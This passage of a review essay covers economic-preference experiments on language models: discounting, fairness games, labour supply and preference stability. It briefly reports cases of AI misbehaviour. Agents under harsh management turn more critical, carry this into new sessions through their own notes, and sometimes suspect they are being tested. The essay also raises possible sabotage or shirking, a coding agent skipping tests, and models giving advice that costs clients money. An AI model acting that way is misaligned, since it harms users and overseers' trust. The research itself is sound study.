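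The reasoning didn't always match the answer either. Playing a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. In the same role, the larger Qwen3-8B chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 questions when it reasoned first. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control. Real heroin patients discount the future about twice as steeply as other people, so the model was probably drawing on stories of recovery rather than on how patients choose.

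Another test had a correct answer. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, given a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Among the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 were right 95 to 100% of the time. Stronger models are clearly better at respecting a deadline, but this doesn't show that they have a stable discount rate, because the deadline alone decides the answer.

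### Can delay cost a model anything?

Arguably, none of these experiments measures patience, because the models neither receive a reward nor wait for one. A person who chooses $55 next month over $50 now may need the money sooner, or the payer may disappear. Goli and Singh cleared the conversation before every new question, so a model's choice to wait had no effect on later questions. If waiting has no downside for a model, its preference for the smaller, sooner sum probably comes from text about people who do have to wait.

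This objection is sound for the model's own interests, but a model's choices can still cost someone else money. Goli and Singh point out that language models may come to recommend mortgages, investments and insurance, and Mazyaki and colleagues worry that assistants will nudge their users towards short-sighted choices. In such cases, the client is the one who waits for the reward, and she gains or loses from the model's default preference between sooner and later rewards.

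Suppose a client can take $1,000 now or $2,000 in a year. An adviser that applied GPT-4's discount rate of 119% would value the later payment at about $914 and tell her to take the $1,000. If her own discount rate is 30%, the later payment is worth about $1,538 to her. GPT-4 is now far behind the strongest models, so the example shows what a bad default could cost rather than what a current assistant would recommend. Too much patience could also hurt her, for instance if the adviser locked up money she needed for next month's rent.

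Models also face choices between sooner and later rewards outside finance. A coding agent can finish sooner by skipping tests, leaving its user to deal with the errors later. A model that looks for work on someone's behalf has to decide how long to wait for a better offer, and researchers can infer a discount factor from that decision too.

Most of the prompts in these studies ask the model to choose for itself or in an assigned role, and it might use a different discount rate when choosing for a client. A direct test would describe the client's income, debts and plans, then check whether the model chooses the later reward more often for a client with savings than for one whose rent is due.

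## Fairness in dictator and ultimatum games

Economists use dictator and ultimatum games to measure how much money people will give up for a fair result. Both games involve dividing a sum between two people, so one goes without whatever the other keeps. Choices between gambles or payment dates, by contrast, affect only the person who gets the money.

### Rules and human play

In the dictator game, the recipient must accept whatever the dictator gives. With 10 units to divide, a dictator who cares only about her own payoff keeps all 10.

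In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. If offers must be in whole units, a responder who cares only about money will therefore accept 1. A proposer who expects this offers 1 and keeps 9.

People are more generous than this. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) takes its human benchmarks from reviews that pool many experiments. On average, dictators give away 28% of the money, proposers offer 40%, and responders reject 16% of offers. The most common ultimatum offer is an even split, according to *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). Most participants in these experiments were from universities in Europe, North America and Israel, and offers and rejections vary across cultures.

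A dictator's gift is better evidence of a concern for fairness than a proposer's offer, because the recipient cannot refuse the gift. A proposer may offer 4 units because he thinks it fair, or because he expects the responder to reject an offer of 2.

### A utility function for fairness

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that fits both games. For a player who receives *x* while the other receives *y*, it is:

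U = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The weight α measures how much a player dislikes having less money than the other player, and β measures how much she dislikes having more. If both are zero, she cares only about her own money.

Suppose a dictator gives away *g* of her 10 units, where *g* is at most 5. She keeps 10 − *g* and is ahead by 10 − 2*g*, so her utility is 10 − *g* − β(10 − 2*g*). Each extra unit she gives costs her 1 in money but narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β to her. If β is above 0.5, she gives until the shares are equal, and if it is below 0.5, she gives nothing. At β = 0.6, keeping everything has a utility of 4 and sharing equally has a utility of 5. She never gives more than half, because she would then lose money and fall behind.

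If a responder accepts an offer of 2, the proposer keeps 8 and the responder is behind by 6, so his utility is 2 − 6α. If he rejects it, both get nothing and his utility is zero, so he rejects the offer if α is above one third. By the same calculation, he rejects an offer of 1 if α is above 0.125, 3 if it is above 0.75, and 4 if it is above 2. He accepts an offer of 5 at any value of α.

The function is crude because it predicts that a dictator gives either nothing or half, unless β is exactly 0.5. An average gift of 28% would therefore have to come from people with different values of β.

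### Ten models as dictators

A researcher can also work backwards from a player's choices to infer the weights. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues did this for ten open-weight models from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper published in January 2026. All ten models are now well behind the strongest systems.

In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the second player can, unusually, reject the offer, but the first player then keeps the whole pot. Rejection can't hurt the first player, so a self-interested one still offers nothing. As a check, they also ran a "pie game", in which the first player splits the pot into two shares and the second player picks one. Even a selfish first player should split the pot equally, and the eight models in this check all chose roughly equal shares.

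In the dictator game, a model's offer often depended on its role. In the table, "adviser" means the model advised the dictator, "Player A" means it read about two players and took the dictator's part, and "you" means the prompt addressed it as the dictator. The offers come from the paper's regressions, for prompts that did not ask for a reason. Cook and colleagues report the weights as logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary numbers. They also use α for being ahead, the reverse of the usual lettering, so the table names the weights in words.

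| Model | Offer as adviser | Offer as Player A | Offer as "you" | Weight on being ahead | Weight on being behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
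| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Whether a model advised the dictator or played the dictator itself made a large difference for four models, while the size of the pot made almost no difference for any. Mistral Small 3.1 favored the person it was advising, telling the dictator to give away about 1%, but it gave 44% when it played the dictator itself. A single weight on being ahead can't describe both choices.

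Cook and colleagues cite average weights for people of 0.42 and 0.49, from a meta-study by Nunnari and Pozzi. All but one of the models' fitted weights on being ahead are far above both figures, although the estimate for Scout is very imprecise. Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could fit except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people.

This conclusion is reasonable for the weight on being ahead but not for the weight on being behind. The analysis assumes that the probability that a model chooses each offer follows the softmax formula, with a noise parameter, λ, in place of temperature. As offers rise towards half, the logarithm of the probability changes at a rate of (2 × weight on being ahead − 1)/λ. Above half, it falls at a rate of (1 + 2 × weight on being behind)/λ. A set of offers can reveal these two rates, but the formula has three unknowns (the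 two weights and λ), so many combinations of them fit equally well.

For example, Phi 4's published estimates are weights of 1.48 on being ahead and 1.82 on being behind, with a λ of 0.31, though weights of 0.81 and 0.24 with a λ of 0.10 predict the same offers. If neither weight can be negative, Phi 4's weight on being ahead must be at least 0.71, which is still more than the human average. But its weight on being behind could be zero or very large, since a dictator never has to be behind. An ultimatum responder's decisions would measure that weight better.

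### The same payoffs as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues next reworded the game but kept its payoffs, a method they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer a buyer a discount of *p*. The trader receives (1 − *p*) × $100,000 if the buyer accepts, or sells at the market price for the full $100,000 if the buyer refuses. The trader has the dictator's role, and the discount is the gift.

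The even splits mostly disappeared. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing, though one of them, Scout, had offered 46% when the prompt addressed it as the dictator. In several other versions by Cook and colleagues, offers generally fell as the players became more anonymous and the task looked less like dividing a sum, though the exact response varied by model.

This is a framing effect, but the original even splits may still be meaningful. Few people think a trader owes a stranger a discount, and experiments have found that people also give less when they feel more distant from the recipient. Someone who cares about fairness might split a windfall equally and still sell currency at the market price.

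### Personas

Assigning a persona had much less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans from a dataset released by NVIDIA and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The choice of persona accounted for about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other models.

Gemma 3, which always gave nothing without a persona, sometimes gave something when it had one. It tended to keep more when the persona had studied business, education, or science and engineering. The other models mostly still offered about half and adapted their explanations to the persona. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and said this was consistent with her professional values.

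Horton's GPT-3 model changed its choices much more when told to care only about fairness than these models did when given personas. Unlike a persona's age, job and home town, that instruction specifies what to do with the money. The weak effect of the personas therefore isn't strong evidence that the models' sharing is hard to change.

### Control vectors

Control vectors change the model's internal activity rather than its instructions. The method resembles the one Rios-Sialer and colleagues used to steer a model's patience, except that the vectors come from comparing pairs of prompts.

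Cook and colleagues wrote many pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words. In one pair, the first prompt began "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the second "You are a fair and equitable agent". They subtracted the model's activations for the second prompt from those for the first to get a control vector, *v*. When the model later answers a new prompt, they add a multiple of *v* to the activations entering each layer, so a layer that would have received *h* receives *h* + *s* × *v*. A positive *s* should push the model towards self-interest, and a negative *s* towards fairness.

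All the pairs used the currency version of the game. The vectors changed offers only slightly in that version, which already pushes models strongly towards self-interest, but much more in the ordinary dictator game. Across Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, higher values of *s* tended to move offers towards zero, while negative values tended to move them towards half. Even Gemma 3 moved towards equal splits, but only at extreme strengths.

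The vectors therefore captured something that applies beyond currency trades, but it may not be a preference. The prompts used to create a vector tell the model to be fair or rational, so adding the vector may just work like giving that instruction. As with patience, steering does not set a precise weight. It also worked less well in a job-search task than in these simple games.

### Proposers and responders

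Araujo and Uhlig tested both roles in the ultimatum game. They asked six models how they would divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and separately asked for the smallest share they would accept. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The prompts gave no information about either player's wealth. They ran each combination at least 50 times, and the table gives the averages across all of them.

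| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the strictly logical *Star Trek* character, a model offers almost nothing and accepts almost anything, as self-interest predicts. In "human mode", it offers about half and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away considerably more than half. GPT-5 mini came closest to Spock mode in both roles, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B were the most altruistic on average.

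Most of the models switched between patterns of offers. According to a regression that accounts for 94% of the variation in its offers, the DeepSeek model offered a person about half the money at every stake, whether playing for itself or advising someone. When it played for itself against another AI, its offers fell from about 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. When it advised a person playing against an AI, it recommended offering about 10% at every stake. Llama 3.3 70B changed even more with its role. It offered roughly 92% of $10 when playing for itself against another AI, but recommended only about 20% when advising a person.

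Higher stakes made four of the six models less generous. Each tenfold increase in the pot lowered the average offer by about 5 percentage points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for the larger Llama and 13 for the smaller one. GPT-5 mini's offers didn't change, and Gemma's rose. The Fehr–Schmidt function predicts no change in the share offered, because the increase multiplies every term by ten. A proposer might still expect a responder to refuse $1 out of $10 but not $1,000 out of $10,000. Recipients in the dictator game can't refuse, which may explain why Cook and colleagues found no effect of pot size there.

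These defaults could lose a client money. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a person would refuse any offer below 25%. When GPT-5 mini advised a person on what to offer another person, it recommended about 3.5% on average. Under this assumption, the client would forgo about 92% of the payoff they could have had. DeepSeek's advice for a person facing an AI was worse. It recommended offering 10%, less than the average minimum DeepSeek would accept as the AI responder, so a client whose opponent used the same model would have received nothing.

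The very generous offers may reflect overcautious bargaining more than altruism. The models mostly explained them as a way to avoid rejection. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI so that the AI would accept, though nearly any responder would have accepted half. The explanations also contained mistakes, such as calling the game zero-sum when a rejection leaves both players with nothing.

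The prompt's wording may also have contributed. The model had "$10 to distribute" and had to fill in one amount to keep and another to "distribute". A model could have read the second amount as the whole $10 and entered zero for the first. This can't explain Mistral's $9, but it might explain some of the offers close to 100%.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite produced the generous offers. They did not compare any model with its base version, so this is a guess. GPT-5 mini offered the least, even though it is also trained to be a helpful assistant.

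Results for newer models also differ by developer. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Claude models offered 40 to 50% in ultimatum games, close to the human average, while OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less. The stronger models played each game only once against each opponent, so their individual results are imprecise.

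### Fairness or a famous game?

The ultimatum game has been a standard experiment since the 1980s, and the training text of any large model contains many discussions of it. A model that offers half may have a default concern for fairness, or it may recognise the game and give the answer it learned from those discussions.

The reasons that Cook and colleagues collected include some of the best evidence that models recognize these games. Phi 4 justified a gift of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted." That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in their dictator game a rejection would have given Phi 4 the whole pot. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it offered almost nothing and explained, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Both models seem to have responded as if they were playing a better-known game than the one in the prompt. Other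 responses referred to research on these games.

The currency version is weaker evidence. Based on the models' written reasoning, Cook and colleagues report that its wording worked at least partly by steering the models away from the academic literature. But the new wording also removed the idea that two people were sharing a sum, so both explanations predict a drop in giving.

Araujo and Uhlig consider a "parrot mode", in which models copy published results, and conclude from the models' explanations that it plays little or no role. The explanations are weak evidence either way because, as Araujo and Uhlig warn, a stated reason may not be what produced an offer. The offers are better evidence against simple copying, since people rarely offer 68% or 92% in published experiments, and copying doesn't readily explain why DeepSeek recommended 10% for an AI and half for a person.

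The difference between advising and playing is also hard to explain by recognition of the game alone. Mistral Small 3.1 was given the same game in both roles, but it offered 1% when advising and 44% when playing. A concern for fairness doesn't fully explain this either, unless that concern gives way to the client's interests when the model is advising.

In August 2026, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game to try to separate models' recognition of the game from their response to its payoffs. In his version, the players split 100 points, and a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should reject anything below 40, while one who follows the familiar human pattern should reject offers below about a third and accept 33 or 37. He gave twelve small open-weight models the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, in both the standard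 game and his version.

Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, put its cut-off where the new payoffs required. It was also the only model in the group with reasoning training. Two others moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Three had no clear cut-off in the changed game. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in both versions, so it took 10 points when refusing would have given it 40.

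Bin Tareaf's clearest example of a memorised rule is Qwen3-32B. It had no cut-off in the standard game, but in the changed game it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. This cut-off doesn't prove that the model was following a remembered rule, because the Fehr–Schmidt function could also explain it. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, the responder ends up 40 points ahead, which the responder may dislike. With a β of 0.2 and an α of zero, rejecting has a utility of 40 − 0.2 × 40, or 32, so such a responder would reject 30 and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did.

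Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the games, and found that their answers did not predict how they played. In the standard games, only one of the twelve models matched the average human offer in the ultimatum game, and none matched average human giving in the dictator game. Models that reproduced published averages would have come closer. The models tested might still have learned a looser rule, such as "a fair split is half", without remembering any experiment.

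Recognition of familiar games seems to explain some of the answers, particularly where a model gives reasons that belong to another game. The evidence for a general concern for fairness is weaker, because the offers change so much with the model's role and with who the other player is. More plausibly, these small models have learned separate patterns for a fair-minded player, a loyal adviser and a game theorist, and the prompt's wording affects which one they follow.

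This is less clear for stronger models. Affonso gave his 25 models the standard games with neutral labels for the options. He planned to repeat them with different cover stories but did not do so at scale, so the Claude models' offers of 40 to 50% could equally well reflect either a concern for fairness or recognition of the games.

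## Work, leisure and pay

How much time people will give up for pay depends partly on how much money they already have, so work is an obvious place to look for an effect of wealth on preferences. Dictator and ultimatum games don't measure this, because the players divide money that nobody had to earn. Hanson expects rich, safe people to work shorter hours, but ordinary economics makes the same prediction, so shorter hours wouldn't specifically support his view. It also isn't clear what value leisure has for a language model.

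### Hours, wages and unearned income

Economists treat leisure as something a worker buys. Leisure here means any time outside paid work, including housework. An employee who earns $20 an hour gives up $20 for each hour of leisure, so her wage is the price of her leisure.

Suppose she has 80 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, and her utility is ln(*c*) + ln(*L*), where *c* is her weekly spending and *L* her hours of leisure. Each extra dollar or hour then matters less to her than the one before. If she works *H* hours at a wage of *w* and also receives *N* dollars a week that she did not earn, she spends *wH* + *N*. She should keep working until the spending from one more hour adds as much utility (*w*/*c*) as the lost leisure takes away (1/*L*). Solving for her hours gives:

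H = 40 − N/(2w)

For example, a worker with no unearned income might work 40 hours a week. If she then receives an inheritance that pays her $400 a week, she might cut her hours to 30, although her wage is the same. This fall in hours is the income effect.

A pay rise is harder to interpret because it makes her richer, which reduces her hours, but also makes leisure more expensive, which increases them. In this example, the two effects cancel if she has no unearned income. If she has the inheritance, doubling her wage to $40 raises her hours from 30 to 35. A clean test of whether wealth makes people work less therefore changes their unearned income but not their wage.

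### What leisure could mean for a model

A language model has no wages to spend, and it doesn't do something else when it stops producing text. A researcher could still offer it a choice between a long task and a short one, or between dull work and a subject of its own choosing. Consistent choices would count as an elicited preference, but a model that picked the short task might only be trying to save the user time. It is just as hard to interpret an agent that stops moving in a survival simulation once it is well supplied, because it may have no goal left.

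Having a model play a human worker is easier. A researcher might prompt it with "You are a nurse who has just inherited $200,000. How many hours a week will you work?" As with the retired bus driver offered a gamble, the answer would reflect what the model has learned about such people rather than its own default.

A textbook problem states the worker's utility function and has one correct answer. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-ME*, divided microeconomics into 58 skills, including labour supply, and tested 27 models on many of them. The commercial models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did fairly well on questions about labour-supply functions. They did much worse at planning spending over several periods, often because they solved an easier problem than the one given. In 36.2% of its wrong answers to these questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated two years of future income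 as if it all arrived at the same time.

The answer format may also have helped the models. On questions about how much labour a firm should use to maximise its profit, every correct answer that Raman and colleagues spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from trying out the listed options. When the options appeared only after the model had finished reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on profit questions fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, close to chance. The early reasoning model o1-preview was the most accurate on all 13 skills it was tested on, and today's models would probably do better. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can work out how many hours someone else would choose to work, given that person's tastes.

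### Pay against flexibility

In a field experiment published in 2017, Mas and Pallais had applicants for a real call-centre job choose between a standard 40-hour week in an office and the same work under a different arrangement, such as working from home or setting their own schedule. The wages varied, so an applicant might have to give up $2.50 an hour to work from home, earning $16.50 instead of the $19 offered for the office job.

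*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested eight language models on the same choices, including the recent GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. As the wage gap changed, the share of human applicants choosing the flexible job changed gradually, while the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. Averaged over the five arrangements, the closest model's curve was $1.55 an hour from the applicants'.

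The study also tested decision models, a new kind of AI model that gives a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. The four that scored highest on a general test of decision-making came closer to the applicants than any language model did. The closest differed from the applicants by $1.14 an hour.

Saxena and colleagues treat the abrupt switch as a weakness, which it is if the aim is to simulate a workforce. But a single consistent person would also switch abruptly. Someone who values working from home at $2 an hour accepts any smaller pay cut and refuses any larger one. The human curve is gradual largely because applicants value flexibility differently. An estimated 25 to 30% also chose at random, but the researchers corrected for this. The abrupt switch therefore suggests that each language model had a fairly definite price for flexibility, at least with this prompt.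 The distance between the curves doesn't show whether that price was too high or too low.

Flexibility also differs from leisure. Only two of the five arrangements let applicants choose to work fewer than 40 hours, so a preference for any of the other three is weak evidence of how much someone wants to work.

### The reservation wage

Job seekers also trade money against time when they decide how long to hold out for a better offer. In the economist McCall's 1970 model, an unemployed worker receives one wage offer a day. If she accepts it, she earns that wage every day from then on. If she refuses, she collects a benefit, *b*, and gets a new offer the next day. Her reservation wage, *R*, is the lowest offer she would accept.

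Let *d* be her discount factor for a delay of one day. Accepting a wage of *w* is worth *w* + *dw* + *d*²*w* and so on, which adds up to *w*/(1 − *d*). Refusing is worth today's benefit plus *d* times the value of being able to choose again tomorrow. At the reservation wage, accepting and refusing are equally good, so refusing is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Tomorrow she will take whichever is better, the new wage or further searching, so:

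R/(1 − d) = b + d × E[max(w, R)]/(1 − d)

E stands for the average over possible offers. Multiplying by 1 − *d* gives:

R = (1 − d) × b + d × E[max(w, R)]

For example, suppose that offers of 10 and 20 are equally likely and the benefit is 5. If *R* lies between 10 and 20, the average in the formula is (*R* + 20)/2, and solving for *R* gives 10(1 + *d*)/(2 − *d*). The reservation wage falls from about 17.3 at a discount factor of 0.9 to about 11.4 at 0.6, because a less patient worker gains less from waiting.

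If the only possible wages were 10 and 20, these two workers would both refuse 10 and accept 20, as would anyone with a discount factor above 0.5. A researcher therefore has to offer many different wages to find the lowest one a job seeker will accept, and can then calculate the discount factor from it.

A taste for leisure can distort this calculation by making a worker look more patient than she is. Suppose free time is worth another 5 a day to the less patient worker while she is unemployed. Her benefit is then effectively 10, and her reservation wage rises from 11.4 to 14.3. A researcher who left out the value of her free time would estimate her discount factor at about 0.76 instead of 0.6.

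Her savings don't appear in the formula because she cares only about her total income, and money in the bank adds the same amount whether she accepts an offer or refuses it. This version of the model therefore can't show how wealth should change her behaviour.

### Eight models look for a job

Cook and colleagues gave McCall's problem to eight open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The basic prompt stated the benefit, the average and spread of wages, a daily chance of dying and the current offer. Many models recognised the problem in early tests, so the researchers wrote two other versions in which the model was selling a good or a financial asset.

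For each version and each set of numbers, the researchers recorded the model's answers to a range of offers and applied three tests. A threshold rule had to describe the answers better than a constant chance of accepting. The model had to accept more often above the threshold than below it. It also had to follow the rule more than half the time on each side, which is a lenient standard. If the answers passed, they looked for a discount factor that would produce the same threshold.

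The counts in the table come from the paper's regressions and show how many cases reached each stage. Cook and colleagues report that Gemma 3 almost always had a suitable threshold, so its 1,080 cases are a rough guide to the total.

| Model | Cases with a threshold | Cases with a discount factor | Share of thresholds explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 | 81% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 | 60% |
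| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 | 71% |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 | 68% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 | 43% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 | 82% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | Almost none | – |

By this rough guide, six of the eight models behaved as if they had a reservation wage in more than half of the cases, and four of them did so in nearly all. But a sizeable share of the thresholds could not be matched to any discount factor, often because the model would accept a job that paid less than the unemployment benefit. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer. The reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary one, even though the answer can be calculated.

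Where the researchers could estimate a discount factor, the averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. In the basic prompt, these factors apply to a single day, so even at 0.8, $100 in a week would be worth only $21 today. People are far more patient than that. Cook and colleagues had expected some impatience because developers train models to give users a satisfying answer quickly.

The prompt suggests a different explanation. The model was instructed to maximise its lifetime income, so a dollar next month should count as much as a dollar today, provided the worker lives to collect it. The only reason to settle early was the chance of dying, but seven of the eight models' thresholds showed no clear response to that chance. OLMo 2's threshold rose as the chance of dying increased, when it should have fallen.

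The models may have been using a rule of thumb, such as accepting any offer above the average wage. In an invented example where wages follow a bell curve with an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, the formula implies a discount factor of 0.83 if the benefit is 100 and 0.50 if it is 180, although the model follows the same rule both times. For Mistral Small 3.2 and all three versions of Phi 4, the estimates rose with the average wage and fell with the benefit, as they would under this rule. The estimates should also have fallen when wages were more spread out, but they did not, so the rule is at best part of the explanation.

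The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Describing the task as looking for a job rather than selling a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor by 0.46 and lowered OLMo 2's by 0.52. Personas had little effect. Control vectors could move Phi 4's estimate over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but did not change Gemma 3's. The experiment is better evidence of how small models handle a search problem than of how patient they are.

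### What bad work does to a model's stated views

The jobs in these experiments exist only as descriptions. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, gave models some actual work and then asked about their political views. They published the results as a blog report. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each played "Worker C" in a team of four and summarised a technical document according to a strict set of rules. Across 3,680 sessions, the researchers varied four things:

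- The work: the manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback or sent adequate work back for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- The pay: the four workers received equal credits, or unequal ones based on performance, a coin flip or favouritism towards a system that a human operated.
- The manager's manner: respectful or curt.
- The stakes: the model either read nothing about consequences or learned that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

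Afterwards, the models rated political statements from 1 to 7. Models whose work the manager had repeatedly rejected were more likely to question the system's legitimacy, and the largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was only about 2 to 5% of the scale (0.1 to 0.3 points). Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not. Differences in pay and the manager's manner had no large effect, even when a coin flip had decided the pay.

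Hall and colleagues point out that the effect looks bigger in standardised terms, at 0.6 standard deviations for Sonnet. This is partly because Sonnet's answers vary so little from one session to the next. The raw shift is at most about 0.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of only about half a point.

The effect attributed to overwork may have a different cause. The models in the harsher condition did more rounds of work, but their manager also rejected good work without giving a reason. A group that did as many rounds with clear feedback would have separated the two possible causes.

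In a follow-up of 320 sessions, models wrote notes to future instances of themselves, and new sessions began with these notes. All the new sessions had the easy version of the work, but models that read notes from the harsher condition were still more critical of the system on average. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. The new sessions had no other record of the rejections, so a written description was enough to produce the shift. This matters in practice because developers already use such notes to carry lessons from one session to the next. The researchers call this smaller experiment preliminary.

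One objection is that the models were playing a role. Their training text contains many complaints from badly managed workers, and a model in a similar situation may continue in the same voice. One reader of the report added that human class consciousness depends on material interests and economic dependency, which a model doesn't have. Some of the models' writing also showed that they suspected they were being tested.

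Hall and colleagues largely accept that the models were adopting personas, but argue that the practical risk is the same because an agent playing a resentful worker might decide insurance claims or sort job applications differently. That is a fair point, but they measured survey answers and collected tweets and opinion pieces, so they have not shown that any decision changed. They plan to study whether such agents shirk or sabotage their work. The agents in this experiment had no option to work less, so it did not measure their preferences for leisure.

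### Choosing hours for a worker

In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had five models choose a working week for a described worker. The paper calls the models Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, GPT-mini and Qwen. They chose from 27 options between 5 and 70 hours. For each option, the prompt listed the worker's after-tax income, unmet need and fatigue, along with a score that combined them. To test whether the models follow instructions, the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest score, and they did so in 899 of 900 runs.

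Other prompts added a competing aim by describing a platform that wanted more completed work. Claude still picked the highest-scoring hours in 711 of 720 runs. GPT-mini chose longer hours than the highest-scoring option in 196 runs and shorter hours in 11. It added the most hours for the worst-paid workers, averaging 4.4 extra hours a week at the two lowest wage levels. GLM more often cut hours, mainly for the best-paid workers.

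The poor workers in GPT-mini's results had low wages, not low unearned income, and they also differed from better-paid workers in needs, fatigue and scores, so the pattern doesn't establish that GPT-mini expects poor people to work more. The scoring formula also allows only a small income effect. Each extra dollar adds 1.5 points while the worker has less than $400 a week and 1 point after that, however rich she becomes. An inheritance would therefore reduce the hours that maximize her score only if it lifted her past $400, and then by at most about an eighth.

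In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues removed the score and gave no formula. The models' top choice then matched the researchers' in only 3 of 89 answers, compared with 89 of 89 when the score was visible. The mismatches weren't errors, because the prompt didn't specify how much fatigue a dollar was worth. The models' rankings must reflect some default way of weighing income against effort, but the low match rate doesn't show whether the models favoured money or rest.

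These experiments provide very little evidence about leisure. To detect an income effect, a researcher would have to change the worker's unearned income, keep her wage the same and record the hours the model chose, and none of the experiments did all three.

Simulated economies could provide such a test. Saxena and colleagues cite one example, EconAgent (2024), in which language models act as the agents in a simulated macroeconomy. If the agents in a simulation choose how much to work and save, its records will contain working hours at many levels of wealth. But comparing rich agents with poor ones could be misleading, because agents that work long hours also build up savings. Richer agents could therefore work more on average even if each agent would work less after a windfall. The researcher would need to give a windfall to randomly chosen agents and compare their hours with those of the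 other agents.

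## Whether the measured preferences are stable

Some models change their choices when only the wording of a prompt changes. If a simulated worker cuts her hours after a windfall, the cause may be the money or the wording of the sentence that announced it. A researcher therefore needs to know how stable a model's choices are before adding wealth or poverty to the prompt.

### Four tests of a stable trait

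Psychologists use several checks to decide whether a questionnaire measures a lasting trait. Four of them also work for language models:

- Repetition: the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again.
- Rewording: it gives the same answer when the wording, order or format changes but the economic options don't.
- Agreement between tasks: different tasks meant to measure the same preference give matching results.
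- Prediction: the measured preference predicts what the model does in a setting that played no part in the measurement.

A model that passes one stability test may fail another. A model that always prints the first option passes the repetition test but fails the rewording test when the rewording swaps the options. A model that calculates the average payoff of every gamble passes both, but its answers don't show how it would rank two funds with unknown odds. A model may also answer two laboratory tasks consistently because it recognises both as experiments, and those answers may still be a poor guide to how it would manage a shared budget.

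A model that fails the first test may still pass the last. Its individual answers may vary widely around a steady average, and that average may be enough to predict its behaviour over a hundred decisions.

### Repeating and rewording one gamble

On the rewording test, several of the small models that Buchanan and Foster studied changed their choices when the options were reordered, a worse third portfolio was added or the question was rephrased. The strongest models are much steadier, at least on simple gambles.

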